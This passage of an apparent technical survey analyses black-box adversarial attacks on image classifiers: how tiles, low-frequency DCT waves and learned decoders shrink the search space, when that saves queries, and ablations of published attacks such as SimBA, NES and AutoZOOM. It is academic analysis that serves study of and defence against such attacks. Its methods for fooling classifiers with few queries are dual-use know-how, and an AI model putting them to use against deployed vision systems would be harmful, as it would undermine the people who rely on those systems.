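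With the constants given above, the DCT preserves l2 length exactly, so the wave with a strength of 16 has an l2 length of 16 in pixels. Roith and colleagues use this to enforce the l2 bound directly on the wave strengths. Clipping the final image to valid pixel values can only shorten the perturbation, so the bound still holds.

SimBA relies on the same property. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount of one pattern at a time and never reuses a pattern. Because the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, the perturbation's length after T accepted steps of size s is √T × s. With its step size of 0.2, SimBA reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps, whether the patterns are single pixel values or waves. It can therefore switch between the two without rescaling.

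The l-infinity bound is harder to enforce on waves, because several small waves can peak at the same pixel. If the four lowest waves on the 4 × 4 image each have a strength of 8, the top-left pixel changes by 2 + 2.6 + 2.6 + 3.4 = 10.6, over the limit of 8. Clipping that pixel to 8 meets the limit, but changing a single pixel adds all sixteen frequencies, so the result is no longer a sum of the four low ones. Scaling the whole perturbation down by a quarter would keep it a sum of those four but weaken the change everywhere.

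Limiting the wave strengths in advance would be far too strict. With 28 × 28 frequencies on a 224 × 224 image, a pixel can change by up to 0.24 times the l2 length of the perturbation in its channel. Guaranteeing a bound of 0.05 without clipping would require keeping that length below about 0.2, whereas changing every pixel in the channel by 0.05 gives a length of 11.2.

The way an attacker enforces the bound can affect query counts even when the optimizer and the search space stay the same. If the attacker clips only the submitted image, many different points in the search space produce the same image, so the optimizer gets the same feedback for all of them. The attacker can instead move each new point back within the bound, or write each change as ε tanh(z), which never exceeds ε. In an l-infinity test on CIFAR-10, Roith and colleagues ran a diagonal version of the evolution strategy CMA-ES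 over all the pixels. When they clipped the submitted image, successful attacks averaged 984 queries and 0.5% of images resisted attack. When they used the tanh form, attacks averaged 840 queries and none failed.

### When only the steps are smooth

Some attacks apply the map to each step rather than to the whole perturbation. This often makes no difference, since adding two tiled patterns gives another tiled pattern. But many l-infinity attacks, including the bandit attack, use only the sign of the estimated gradient and move every pixel by the same amount. Taking the sign keeps a tiled estimate tiled, but it turns a low-frequency estimate into flat regions whose sharp edges contain high frequencies, so the perturbation is no longer confined to low frequencies.

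The starting point can also lie outside the small space. The attack of Li and colleagues starts from a picture of a different class and moves it, using smooth steps, towards the picture the result should resemble. Until the attacker clips pixel values, the difference between the two pictures is a shrunken copy of the original difference plus a sum of smooth patterns. The final perturbation can therefore have a lot of fine detail even though the optimizer never searched over it.

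### Patterns learned from data

An attacker can also learn the patterns from examples. Besides a bilinear version, Li and colleagues tested one that uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They computed a surrogate network's gradients on many images and used the leading components as patterns. The attacker needs a surrogate and a set of images, though the surrogate needn't share the target's training data. Storing the patterns also takes a lot of memory. For a 224×224 colour image, 2,352 learned patterns contain about 354 million numbers, while tiles and waves can be generated from a formula.

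An autoencoder is a more flexible alternative. It pairs a network that compresses an input to a short code with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder on unlabelled images and searched over the codes, using the decoder as T. Training took computing time but no queries to the target. On ImageNet the code was 1.15% of the size of the image, equivalent to a 32 × 32 grid in each channel. They also offered a version that uses bilinear resizing and needs no training.

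In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues trained their autoencoder on gradients instead of pictures. They computed gradients on a reference model, then used an explanation method to find the parts of each gradient that mattered most to the model's decision. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct both the full gradient and those parts. During the attack, the decoder turns short random vectors into full-size trial directions. The attacker needs a reference model and some images, but these can differ considerably from the target and its data. In one experiment, they used photographs of faces to attack a classifier of bird species.

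A decoder isn't a sum of fixed patterns, so the simple rules for lengths no longer apply, and the attacker has to check the bound on the full-size result. As with BASES, some of the query savings may come from knowledge gained beforehand rather than from the small number of variables.

### Changing only some of the pixels

An attacker can also reduce the number of variables by leaving most pixels unchanged. The variables might be the pixel values in one 50 × 50 region, or in a sparse grid of 2,500 separate pixels. Either choice gives 7,500 variables, as many as a 50 × 50 grid of tiles, but changes only 5% of the pixels. A perturbation has the same l-infinity and l2 lengths in these variables as in the full image, because each variable is a single pixel value.

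However, the two searches can reach very different perturbations. With an l-infinity bound of 0.05, changing the 7,500 tile variables can produce a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 19.4, the same as a search over every pixel. Changing 7,500 separate pixel values in a region can reach only 4.3. Searching a region allows finer detail than tiling but leaves most of the image unchanged. The region can also depend on the image. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that separates each image into a simple background and a sparse foreground, then changes only the foreground.

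Sparse attacks go further by limiting the L0 norm, the number of values that change (*RLGPA*, 2026). If the attack also chooses which pixels to change, their positions become variables. Roith and colleagues describe each changed pixel by two coordinates and three colour values, so a one-pixel attack has just five variables, but the search is still hard. Even if each colour could change by only +1 or −1, a 224 × 224 image would have 8 × 224² = 401,408 possible one-pixel changes. A small shift in a coordinate also often has no effect, because the position rounds to the same pixel.

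The same idea works for larger shapes, such as the strokes of Gupta and colleagues, who limit the total area the strokes may cover. Roith and colleagues also wrote the Square Attack's shapes as a fixed search space, with two coordinates and a side length for each square, so fifty squares have 150 variables. The squares have fixed random signs, and the background is a fixed pattern of vertical stripes, so an attack can change the whole image with fewer variables than a single channel of a 30 × 30 grid.

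## Why a smaller search space can save queries, and what it gives up

Restricting the search to tiles or low-frequency waves reduces the number of variables, but it saves queries only if those patterns can reproduce an unusually large share of the classifier's gradient. A short calculation shows how large that share must be and how much the restriction weakens the attack.

### The condition for saving queries

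Let g be the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the image's d pixel values. If the attacker takes a small step of length s in a direction u of length 1, the margin changes by about

s × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and g. The attacker doesn't know g, so suppose that u is random. If the margin rises, the attacker can step the other way, so only the size of cos θ matters. Its square is easier to work with.

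In the full space, the squared cosines between g and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. A random direction favours none of them, so its expected squared cosine is 1/d. Now restrict u to a subspace with k dimensions. Only the part of g inside the subspace can affect the margin. Let r be that part's share of the squared length of g. The squared cosines of k perpendicular directions in the subspace add up to r, so the expected value is r/k. Compared with the full space, the subspace improves the squared cosine by a factor of

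G = (r/k) ÷ (1/d) = r × d/k

The subspace therefore helps when r is greater than k/d. A randomly chosen subspace contains k/d of the squared length on average, which makes G equal to 1, so random directions within it are no better than random directions in the full space. Optimizers that learn how variables interact may still benefit from having fewer variables.

With the lowest 28 × 28 wave frequencies on a 224 × 224 image, k/d is 1/64. If this subspace contains 10% of the gradient's squared length, G is 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. An estimate that captures 1% of the squared length requires testing about 1,505 perpendicular directions in the full space but only 235 in the subspace.

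Even in this simple model, the saving also depends on the optimizer. An attack that tries random steps of a fixed length, one at a time, lowers the margin in proportion to the cosine itself. It would need only √6.4 ≈ 2.5 times fewer steps, unless the attacker also made the steps longer.

### What the attacker gives up

Under an l2 bound of ε, the best full-space perturbation points directly against g and lowers the margin by ε‖g‖. The best perturbation in the subspace lowers it by √r times that amount, which is about 32% when r is 10%. The table shows both effects for the 28 × 28 frequencies.

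| Share of squared gradient length in the subspace (r) | Improvement in squared cosine (G) | Largest fall in the margin, relative to the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (1/64) | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 22% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 32% |
| 40% | 26 | 63% |

A small query budget makes this loss less important, because the attacker may run out of queries before finding the better perturbations in the full space. Capturing 10% of the squared length of a single gradient in the full space would take about 15,000 directions, more than the usual budget of 10,000 queries.

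Under an l-infinity bound, the attacker can move every value by ε in the more useful direction, so the largest fall in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. With tiling, each tile contributes ε times the absolute value of its summed gradients. Suppose that a tile has four pixels with gradients of 3, 1, 1 and −1:

Separate pixels: ε(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6ε

One tile: ε|3 + 1 + 1 − 1| = 4ε

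The tile loses a third of the possible fall because one pixel has to move the wrong way. It would lose none of it if all four gradients had the same sign, and all of it if they summed to zero. The bandit attack used tiles because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients.

This tile still meets the condition for saving queries. Replacing the gradients by their average of 1 keeps 4 of the 12 units of squared length, so r is 1/3. Since k/d is 1/4, G is 4/3. The same factor applies to random patterns of +ε and −ε. The mean squared change in the margin is 12ε² with four separate random signs and 16ε² with one random sign for the whole tile.

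### Where the linear estimate breaks down

Whether the loss of attacking power matters depends on the image. If the best full-space perturbation could lower the margin by four times its starting value, a subspace that keeps 32% of that reduction still contains an adversarial example. If it could lower the margin by only twice its starting value, the subspace contains none, and further queries can't help.

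The gradient also changes as the attack changes the image, so r may soon differ from its value at the original image. Guo and colleagues tested what an attack can still reach in the smaller space by giving the attacker the network's gradients, so that queries didn't matter. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and kept only the perturbation's lowest frequencies. The perturbation lengths below are converted from their mean squared errors, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

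| Search space | Variables | Approximate l2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 150,528 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 28 × 28 frequencies | 2,352 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 14 × 14 frequencies | 588 | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 7 × 7 frequencies | 147 | 4.8 | 56.0% |

The 28 × 28 space contained an adversarial example for every image, but the changes had to be about 1.6 times as long. The 7 × 7 space was too small for nearly half of the images. The average change in that space was slightly shorter than in the 14 × 14 space, perhaps because the average leaves out the hard images on which it failed.

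If the loss were linear, the smallest successful perturbation would be 1/√r times as long in the subspace as in the full space. A ratio of 1.6 would mean that r is about 40% and G is about 26. But in Guo and colleagues' black-box attacks, restricting the search to low frequencies cut the number of queries by a factor of only 2 to 4. The linear model is therefore more reliable for judging whether a subspace could help than for predicting how much.

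The linear model is least reliable for large changes. In a linear model, if a pattern lowers the margin, its negative must raise it, so a pattern with a random sign can fool the classifier on at most half of the images. Yet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single waves with random signs to ImageNet photographs, and some waves brought a network's accuracy below 30%. Its normal accuracy was 76%, so under the linear model it would have stayed at 38% or higher. One reason may be that, with 999 wrong classes, a wave can push an image towards one wrong class while its negative pushes the image towards another. These waves had an l2 length of 15.7, over three times the usual limit of 5, so the linear model may be more accurate within that limit.

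### One random pattern and no optimizer

The simplest way to test a search space without an optimizer is to draw one random perturbation from it and see whether the classifier makes a mistake. The draw doesn't depend on earlier queries, so any difference in results between spaces comes from the patterns themselves.

Meunier and colleagues did this with tiles on ImageNet images, changing each tile by +ε or −ε with equal probability. They varied the number of tiles and tested ε values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 on Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN. For a given ε, every pattern changes every pixel by the same magnitude, so tile size doesn't affect the pattern's l-infinity or l2 norm, apart from clipping.

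Meunier and colleagues describe the success rate of a single pattern at ε = 0.05 as quite high. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and all four noise strengths. Inception v3 was harder to fool than the other two networks. They tentatively attribute this to its use of filters of several sizes side by side, some of which may react less to a given tile size.

The three networks share the same best number of tiles, even though Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and the other two take images 224 pixels wide. With equal numbers of tiles, Inception v3's tiles are a third wider in pixels. The best scale therefore seems to depend on tile size relative to the image rather than tile width in pixels. This is hard to explain by filter sizes, which are fixed in pixels. A test with closely spaced tile counts might still find small differences between the networks.

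Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with waves on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They drew random perturbations of equal l2 length from DCT spaces of different sizes. The success rate was lowest in the full space and highest in a space of about 28 × 28 frequencies. In the linear model, this peak would mean that the very lowest frequencies are less useful per variable than those just above them, since otherwise an even smaller space would do better. This explanation is uncertain, because the white-box lengths in the table imply a larger G for 14 × 14 frequencies than for 28 × 28.

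A single-draw test can greatly exaggerate how many queries a complete attack would save. With many independent random signs, the change in the margin roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose the margin is four standard deviations from zero when the attacker draws from the full space. About one draw in 31,600 then succeeds. A subspace with G = 6.4 makes the standard deviation 2.5 times as large, so the margin is only 1.58 standard deviations from zero and about one draw in 18 succeeds. The success rate rises about 1,800-fold, but an attack that estimates the gradient would need only 6.4 times fewer queries.

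Much of an untargeted benchmark consists of easy images, for which one of the first random patterns an attack tries can be enough to fool the classifier. Meunier and colleagues attribute their low query counts partly to tiling, because an evolution strategy's first queries are close to random search. One of their attacks had a median of 20 queries on a 30 × 30 grid, far too few to learn much about 2,700 tile values. The Square Attack's striped starting pattern exploits the same weakness to simple patterns. For such images, the choice of patterns matters more than the use of past answers. Hard images are a better test of the optimizer, because the attack runs long enough for it to learn from hundreds or thousands of answers.

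### Which frequencies fool a classifier

Guo and colleagues expected low frequencies to work well because they carry most of a photograph's visible content, so a network should have learned to rely on them. Yin and colleagues found that networks can also use detail that people barely see. ImageNet models trained and tested on only the highest frequencies of images were over 50% accurate, compared with over 30% for models given only blurred blobs of colour.

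Yin and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly by adding one wave at a time, each with the same l2 length, and recording the error rate for each frequency. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This supports using a moderately small DCT space, but not the smallest possible one.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that transforming a pixel gradient into waves gives the gradient with respect to the wave strengths. This holds for the DCT and any other set of perpendicular patterns of length 1, so one can find r by transforming the gradient and adding up the squares of its components at the frequencies in the search space. Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged similar measurements over 1,000 images per dataset. Normally trained ImageNet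 networks generally peaked at middle frequencies, CIFAR-10 networks at high ones, and networks for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at low ones.

Low frequencies can still be a good choice when the gradient peaks at middle frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues added up the squared gradient over rings of roughly equal frequency, and outer rings contain more frequencies. A ring with a radius of 40 contains about four times as many as a ring with a radius of 10. If its total is twice as large, each frequency in it has, on average, only half as much. When each added variable requires more queries, the amount per frequency is what matters to an attacker, so a low-frequency space can meet the condition even when most of the gradient lies elsewhere.

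These measurements also leave out the overall size of the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than other ImageNet networks, but Meunier and colleagues found it harder to fool with random tiles. Both can be true if a large share of Inception v3's gradient is at low frequencies but the whole gradient is small compared with the margin.

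### Fewer variables or lower frequencies

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low frequencies help because they are low or because there are fewer of them. They restricted a gradient-based attack to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. In one setting they kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, or 18.3%. They attacked 1,000 images with l-infinity bounds of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

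Low frequencies always did better than the same number of middle, high or random frequencies. Gaussian smoothing and bilinear upsampling gave similar results to the low-frequency DCT space. The weaker results for random frequencies agree with the calculation above, in which a random subspace weakens the attack without improving its directions. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor explanation for why tiles and waves work.

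But against NASNet, a normally trained network, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one. This is consistent with the query savings in black-box attacks, because Sharma and colleagues' attacker already had the gradient. The attacker didn't need to search for it, so the restriction could only remove useful directions. The experiment therefore shows what a smaller space gives up, but doesn't measure the queries it can save, which are its main benefit.

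They got a different result on a network hardened by adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. On that network, the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one in single-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks. It had no advantage in ten-step untargeted attacks, because the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently. The hardened network was about as vulnerable to low-frequency changes as the normal one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the training had mainly protected it against higher-frequency changes.

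Yin and colleagues saw the same shift on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made a network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added noise confined to a very narrow low-frequency band, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks were concentrated at low frequencies across datasets and architectures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network relied less on high frequencies.

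In a low-frequency space, r should therefore be larger for a hardened network than for a normal one, which increases G and reduces the loss of attacking power. The attack may still take more queries, because adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool overall.

This advantage is smaller on small images. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an l-infinity bound of 8/255, again using its gradients. The success rate was 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies, 46.4% with 16 × 16, 37.0% with 8 × 8 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 space keeps the same proportion of the variables as the 28 × 28 space on ImageNet, 1/64, but it cut the success rate by about half. A reduction that works on ImageNet may therefore not work on CIFAR-10.

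Low-frequency changes are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that, at an l-infinity bound of 16/255, changes limited to 128 × 128 frequencies or fewer were visible, while unrestricted changes were not. Two attacks can therefore meet the same bound and use similar numbers of queries, even though one is more visible than the other.

### Vision transformers

Most black-box attacks were developed on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and compare all the patches with one another. Recent studies disagree about whether this makes transformers more sensitive to low frequencies.

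Several studies suggest that transformers and convolutional networks are vulnerable to different frequencies. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that transformers rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do, which can make them more vulnerable to attacks on selected frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples with full access to each network, blurred them and gradually restored the higher frequencies. On convolutional networks, heavily blurred adversarial images were no more harmful than equally blurred originals, so the attack depended on finer detail. On transformers, accuracy on the adversarial images was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower when only low frequencies remained.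 Most of these tests used CIFAR images, and the result for waves on ImageNet may not apply to them.

*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) compared the high- and low-frequency parts of the gradient on ImageNet. The high-frequency part had 1.75 times the energy (squared length) of the low-frequency part in ResNet-50, but only 0.88 times in the transformer ViT-B/16. If the two parts add up to the whole, low frequencies account for about 36% of the energy in ResNet-50 and 53% in ViT-B/16. The method separates the parts with a slight blur rather than a sharp cut-off, so these percentages aren't values of r for any of the DCT spaces above.

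Other measurements suggest the opposite. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while several convolutional networks became less sensitive at high frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that low frequencies held only 5% to 11% of the gradient energy in four transformer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

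Even 5% could be enough if the band is narrow. Elsewhere in the paper, Nie and colleagues give 0–30 as an example of a low-frequency band. If this means a radius of 30 in the spectrum of a 224-pixel image, the band contains about 5.6% of the frequencies. The three CLIP versions that use images of that size had 10% to 11% of their gradient energy in the low band, so G would be a little under 2. An attacker would gain from searching there, but much less than the 6.4-fold improvement in the earlier example.

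Restricting the search to low frequencies could severely weaken an attack. Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed an l-infinity bound of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255, and that changes of this size left visible waves in the picture. Under a tight bound, a low-frequency search might fail on many images where a slower search over every pixel could eventually succeed. None of these transformer studies counted queries, so they don't show whether the 28 × 28 setting that suited ResNet-50 also suits a transformer.

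## Same optimizer, different search spaces

Running the same optimizer in two search spaces tests the premise that a smaller space saves queries with any optimizer. Several papers from 2017 to 2019 include such a test, usually as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributed. Some of these tests also changed other parts of the attack, so their query savings can't be attributed entirely to the search space.

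### The bandit attack with and without tiles

Ilyas and colleagues argued that NES leaves little room for improvement unless the attacker has extra information. They showed that its gradient estimate is close to a least-squares estimate, which is the best possible without prior knowledge of the gradient. This result covers only the estimation of a single gradient from random queries, so it doesn't rule out better attacks of other kinds. But an attacker does know two things about the gradient. It is similar at neighbouring pixels, which is the reason for using tiles, and it changes little from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients.

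To exploit the similarity between steps, the bandit attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient, v. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss L, and each round takes two queries:

1. The attacker draws a random direction u and forms two candidates, v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far apart they are.
2. The attacker shifts the current image x along each candidate, scaled by a small number c, and submits both images.
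3. The attacker corrects the estimate according to the difference in loss, where η is a step size: v ← v + η × [L(x + c(v + δu)) − L(x + c(v − δu))] / (cδ) × u
4. The attacker moves the image one step along v, brings it back within the perturbation bound, and starts the next round with the same v.

If the loss is nearly linear over these short distances, v cancels out of the difference in step 3. The correction is then what NES would compute from one pair of opposite random directions, so the bandit attack is close to NES, except that it keeps its estimate between steps. In the l-infinity tests, NES used 100 queries for an estimate, took one step and discarded it. The bandit attack takes a step for every two queries and adds each new measurement to its estimate. The formula is for the l2 version. The l-infinity version uses a different update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1,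 and it moves the image by the sign of v.

Tiling changes only the size of v and u, which shrink from 268,203 numbers each to about 7,500 on Inception v3. The table gives the results on that network, with the last column calculated from the failure rates and means.

| Bound | Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Mean on images that NES solves | Mean with 10,000 queries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
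| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, no tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| l2 | Bandit, no tiles | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 4,912 |
| l2 | Bandit, tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,120 |

By the last column, reusing the estimate cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.3 under the l-infinity bound and 1.1 under the l2 bound. Adding tiles cut it by further factors of 1.8 and 1.6, so the tiles saved more queries than the change of optimizer. The mean over successes doesn't show the benefit of reuse under the l-infinity bound, because it rose slightly while the failure rate halved.

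Ilyas and colleagues tested the three attacks on the same 10,000 images and network, with the same bounds and budget, and searched for good settings. However, they list a single set of step sizes for both bandit versions, so the untiled version might have done better with its own. They also didn't test NES with tiles, so the ablation covers three of the four combinations of optimizer and tiling and measures the value of tiles only for an optimizer with a memory.

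### SimBA in pixels and in waves

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker draws a random pattern, either a single pixel value or a low-frequency wave, adds 0.2 times the pattern to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the pattern, and drops it if that doesn't help either. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average because adding the pattern often works.

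SimBA can switch between pixels and waves without rescaling its steps, which avoids the tuning problem in the bandit ablation. On ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the true class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values, and the waves lowered it more on average.

| Test | Search space | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean l2 length | Success rate |
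|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Pixels | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Waves | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, targeted | Pixels | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| ImageNet, targeted | Waves | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Pixels | 322 | 297 | 2.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Waves | 353 | 312 | 2.21 | 100% |

In untargeted ImageNet attacks, searching over waves instead of pixels cut the median number of queries by 38% and the mean by 23%. On another network, DenseNet-121, the wave version also needed fewer queries, fooling the classifier on almost every image within 4,000, compared with 6,000 for the pixel version.

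The waves also made the perturbations shorter. This is consistent with the white-box tests of Guo and colleagues, in which low-frequency perturbations had to be longer, because SimBA doesn't look for the shortest perturbation. The length of its perturbation depends only on the number of accepted steps. A length of 3.98 corresponds to about 396 steps of 0.2, and a length of 3.06 to about 234. Better directions reduce the number of steps, which saves queries and shortens the perturbation.

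In targeted attacks, the waves cut the median query count by 31% but raised the mean by 12%, and the attack failed on 3.5% of images. Most images became easier to attack, but a few became much harder. This may be partly because SimBA never reuses a pattern. SimBA-DCT starts with 2,352 waves and can change the strength of each by only 0.2. After trying them all, it has to move on to higher frequencies, even if a larger change to a low one would have worked. The pixel version doesn't run out of patterns, since its limit of 30,000 iterations covers only a fifth of the pixel values. An optimizer that could return to a useful wave might succeed on the images where SimBA-DCT failed.

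Both versions used the same images, network, loss, step size and iteration limit. Neither had a fixed limit on the l2 length, so the query counts alone understate the advantage of waves in the untargeted test.

### Low-frequency NES and boundary attacks

Guo and colleagues tested restricting two existing attacks to low frequencies. In the official NES code, they changed only the noise used to estimate the gradient, drawing it from the lowest half of the frequencies in each direction. This leaves 37,632 variables on a 224×224 image, a quarter of the full number. The attacks were targeted, with an l-infinity bound of 0.03 and a budget of 100,000 queries.

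On ResNet-50, NES's median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444 in the smaller space and its mean from 31,879 to 17,558, while its success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. If each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the mean fell by a factor of 1.9. This comparison is probably the best evidence that a smaller space helps NES, because so little else changed. Guo and colleagues used the same cut-off for every image and found that NES wasn't very sensitive to it.

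The cut-off was mild. It kept a quarter of the variables, so the improvement factor G from the linear model can't exceed 4, even if the low frequencies contain the whole gradient. If queries fall in proportion to G, a 1.9-fold saving would mean that the low frequencies contain a little under half of the gradient's squared length.

The other attack was the boundary attack, a label-only method from 2017 that starts from random noise the classifier mislabels and moves towards the original picture. In each iteration, the attacker adds random noise to the image while keeping its distance to the original constant, then moves it slightly closer. The attacker keeps the new image only if its label is still wrong. In the low-frequency version, the noise added in each iteration consists of low-frequency waves.

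Guo and colleagues chose the cut-off separately for each image, using a method called Hyperband. They ran several copies of the attack in parallel, limited to the lowest quarter, eighth, sixteenth and thirty-second of the frequencies in each direction. Every 500 iterations they stopped the less successful half of the remaining runs, until one cut-off was left. No fixed cut-off was best throughout. High cut-offs progressed quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while low ones were slower but eventually reached small perturbations.

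The low-frequency version needed a median of 1,128 queries to bring the perturbation's l2 length below 12.27, compared with 4,020 for the original attack. It needed a mean of 2,926 queries to bring the average length down to 6.98, compared with 14,217. These are reductions by factors of 3.6 and 4.9, but the optimizer changed as well as the search space. The original attack makes two queries per iteration, one after adding noise and one after moving closer to the original image. The low-frequency version uses a fixed noise step and makes only one. Adjusting for the extra query lowers the factors to about 1.8 and 2.4. This correction is rough, because Guo and colleagues found that the fixed step also sped up convergence.

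Searching for a cut-off also uses queries. Running four cut-offs for 500 iterations each takes 2,000 queries, more than the median of 1,128. Either the attacks on most images succeeded before the first runs were stopped, or the published counts leave out the discarded runs, in which case a real attacker would need more queries than reported.

Searching low frequencies helped more when the classifier had a defence that removes fine detail. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. The pixel version of the boundary attack made no progress against either defence in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version reached an average l2 length of about 12.

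### GenAttack and ZOO

Other ablations are harder to interpret. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks. It keeps a population of six altered images and ranks them by how strongly the classifier favours the target class. The best image survives unchanged. To replace each of the others, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring those with high scores, and takes each pixel value from one parent or the other. It then randomly changes (mutates) some of the values. Scoring each image takes one query.

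For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues made two changes to this design. They searched over a small grid, apparently 96 × 96 per channel, and enlarged it by bilinear upsampling. They also made mutations rarer and smaller whenever the search stalled. Together, these changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081 on Inception v3, and from 163,995 to 21,966 on an adversarially trained version of the network.

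There are no results for the small grid alone. In a separate test, mutation rates that decreased over time beat fixed ones, so some of the roughly ninefold saving on Inception v3 probably comes from the optimizer.

Even so, the results show how a small search space can affect the ranking of optimizers. Alzantot and colleagues also list a median of 14,737 queries for NES, which searched over every pixel under the same l-infinity bound of 0.05. Without the two changes, the genetic algorithm needed 6.6 times as many queries as NES, but with them it needed 25% fewer. The final figures favor the genetic algorithm, but it searched the small grid and NES didn't. If a smaller search space had reduced its query count as much as in Guo and colleagues' test, NES would have needed fewer queries than the genetic algorithm.

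In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, ZOO searched over a 32 × 32 grid per channel and succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Chen and colleagues ran their ablation on a single image, a picture of a bagel on which this attack had failed, and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano.

Chen and colleagues enlarged the grid during the attack, from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations of 256 queries each, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it failed within 20,000 iterations, which they blame on the size of the search space. The small grid was therefore too coarse to fool the network on this image, and the large one was too slow to search from the start. This was a single image chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. The attack also favoured variables in regions that had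 already changed a lot. Without this preference it needed 17,403 iterations, so the order in which an attack tries its variables also affects how many queries it needs.

### AutoZOOM and its learned decoder

In AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues replaced ZOO's variable-by-variable gradient estimate with one from a single random direction across all the variables, which takes two queries per step. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with bilinear upsampling, they reported that ZOO averaged 2,226,405 queries and succeeded on 76% of images, while AutoZOOM averaged 14,229, or 99% fewer, and succeeded on all of them. Both attacks had the same reduced number of variables, so this saving comes mainly from the optimizer.

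AutoZOOM's first successful perturbations were larger than ZOO's, but the gap in queries hardly narrowed when both attacks had to get below the same l2 threshold. The two optimizers clearly performed very differently in the same small space. However, ZOO is a weak baseline because it uses 256 queries for each update of 128 variables.

Tu and colleagues isolated the effect of the search space by running AutoZOOM first with its learned decoder and then on every pixel value. The decoder reduced queries by 35% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the attack with the decoder averaged 13,525 queries, while the full-space attack didn't succeed within 200,000. Tu and colleagues report a reduction of 95% or more, but the 200,000-query limit only establishes a reduction of at least 93%, or about fifteenfold.

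That is far more than NES or SimBA gained. One random direction gives a very poor estimate of a gradient with 268,203 values, so AutoZOOM had more room to improve in a smaller space. Tu and colleagues appear to have kept the same step size in both spaces, and a better step size for the full space might have narrowed the gap. The test used only 50 ImageNet images.

They also compared the decoder with bilinear upsampling, using the same number of variables for both, so any difference comes from the patterns rather than their number. The table shows the mean number of queries to the first success in targeted attacks, with the same initial weight on the attack loss.

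| Dataset | Bilinear upsampling | Learned decoder | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 624 | 259 | 58% |
| ImageNet | 14,229 | 13,525 | 5% |

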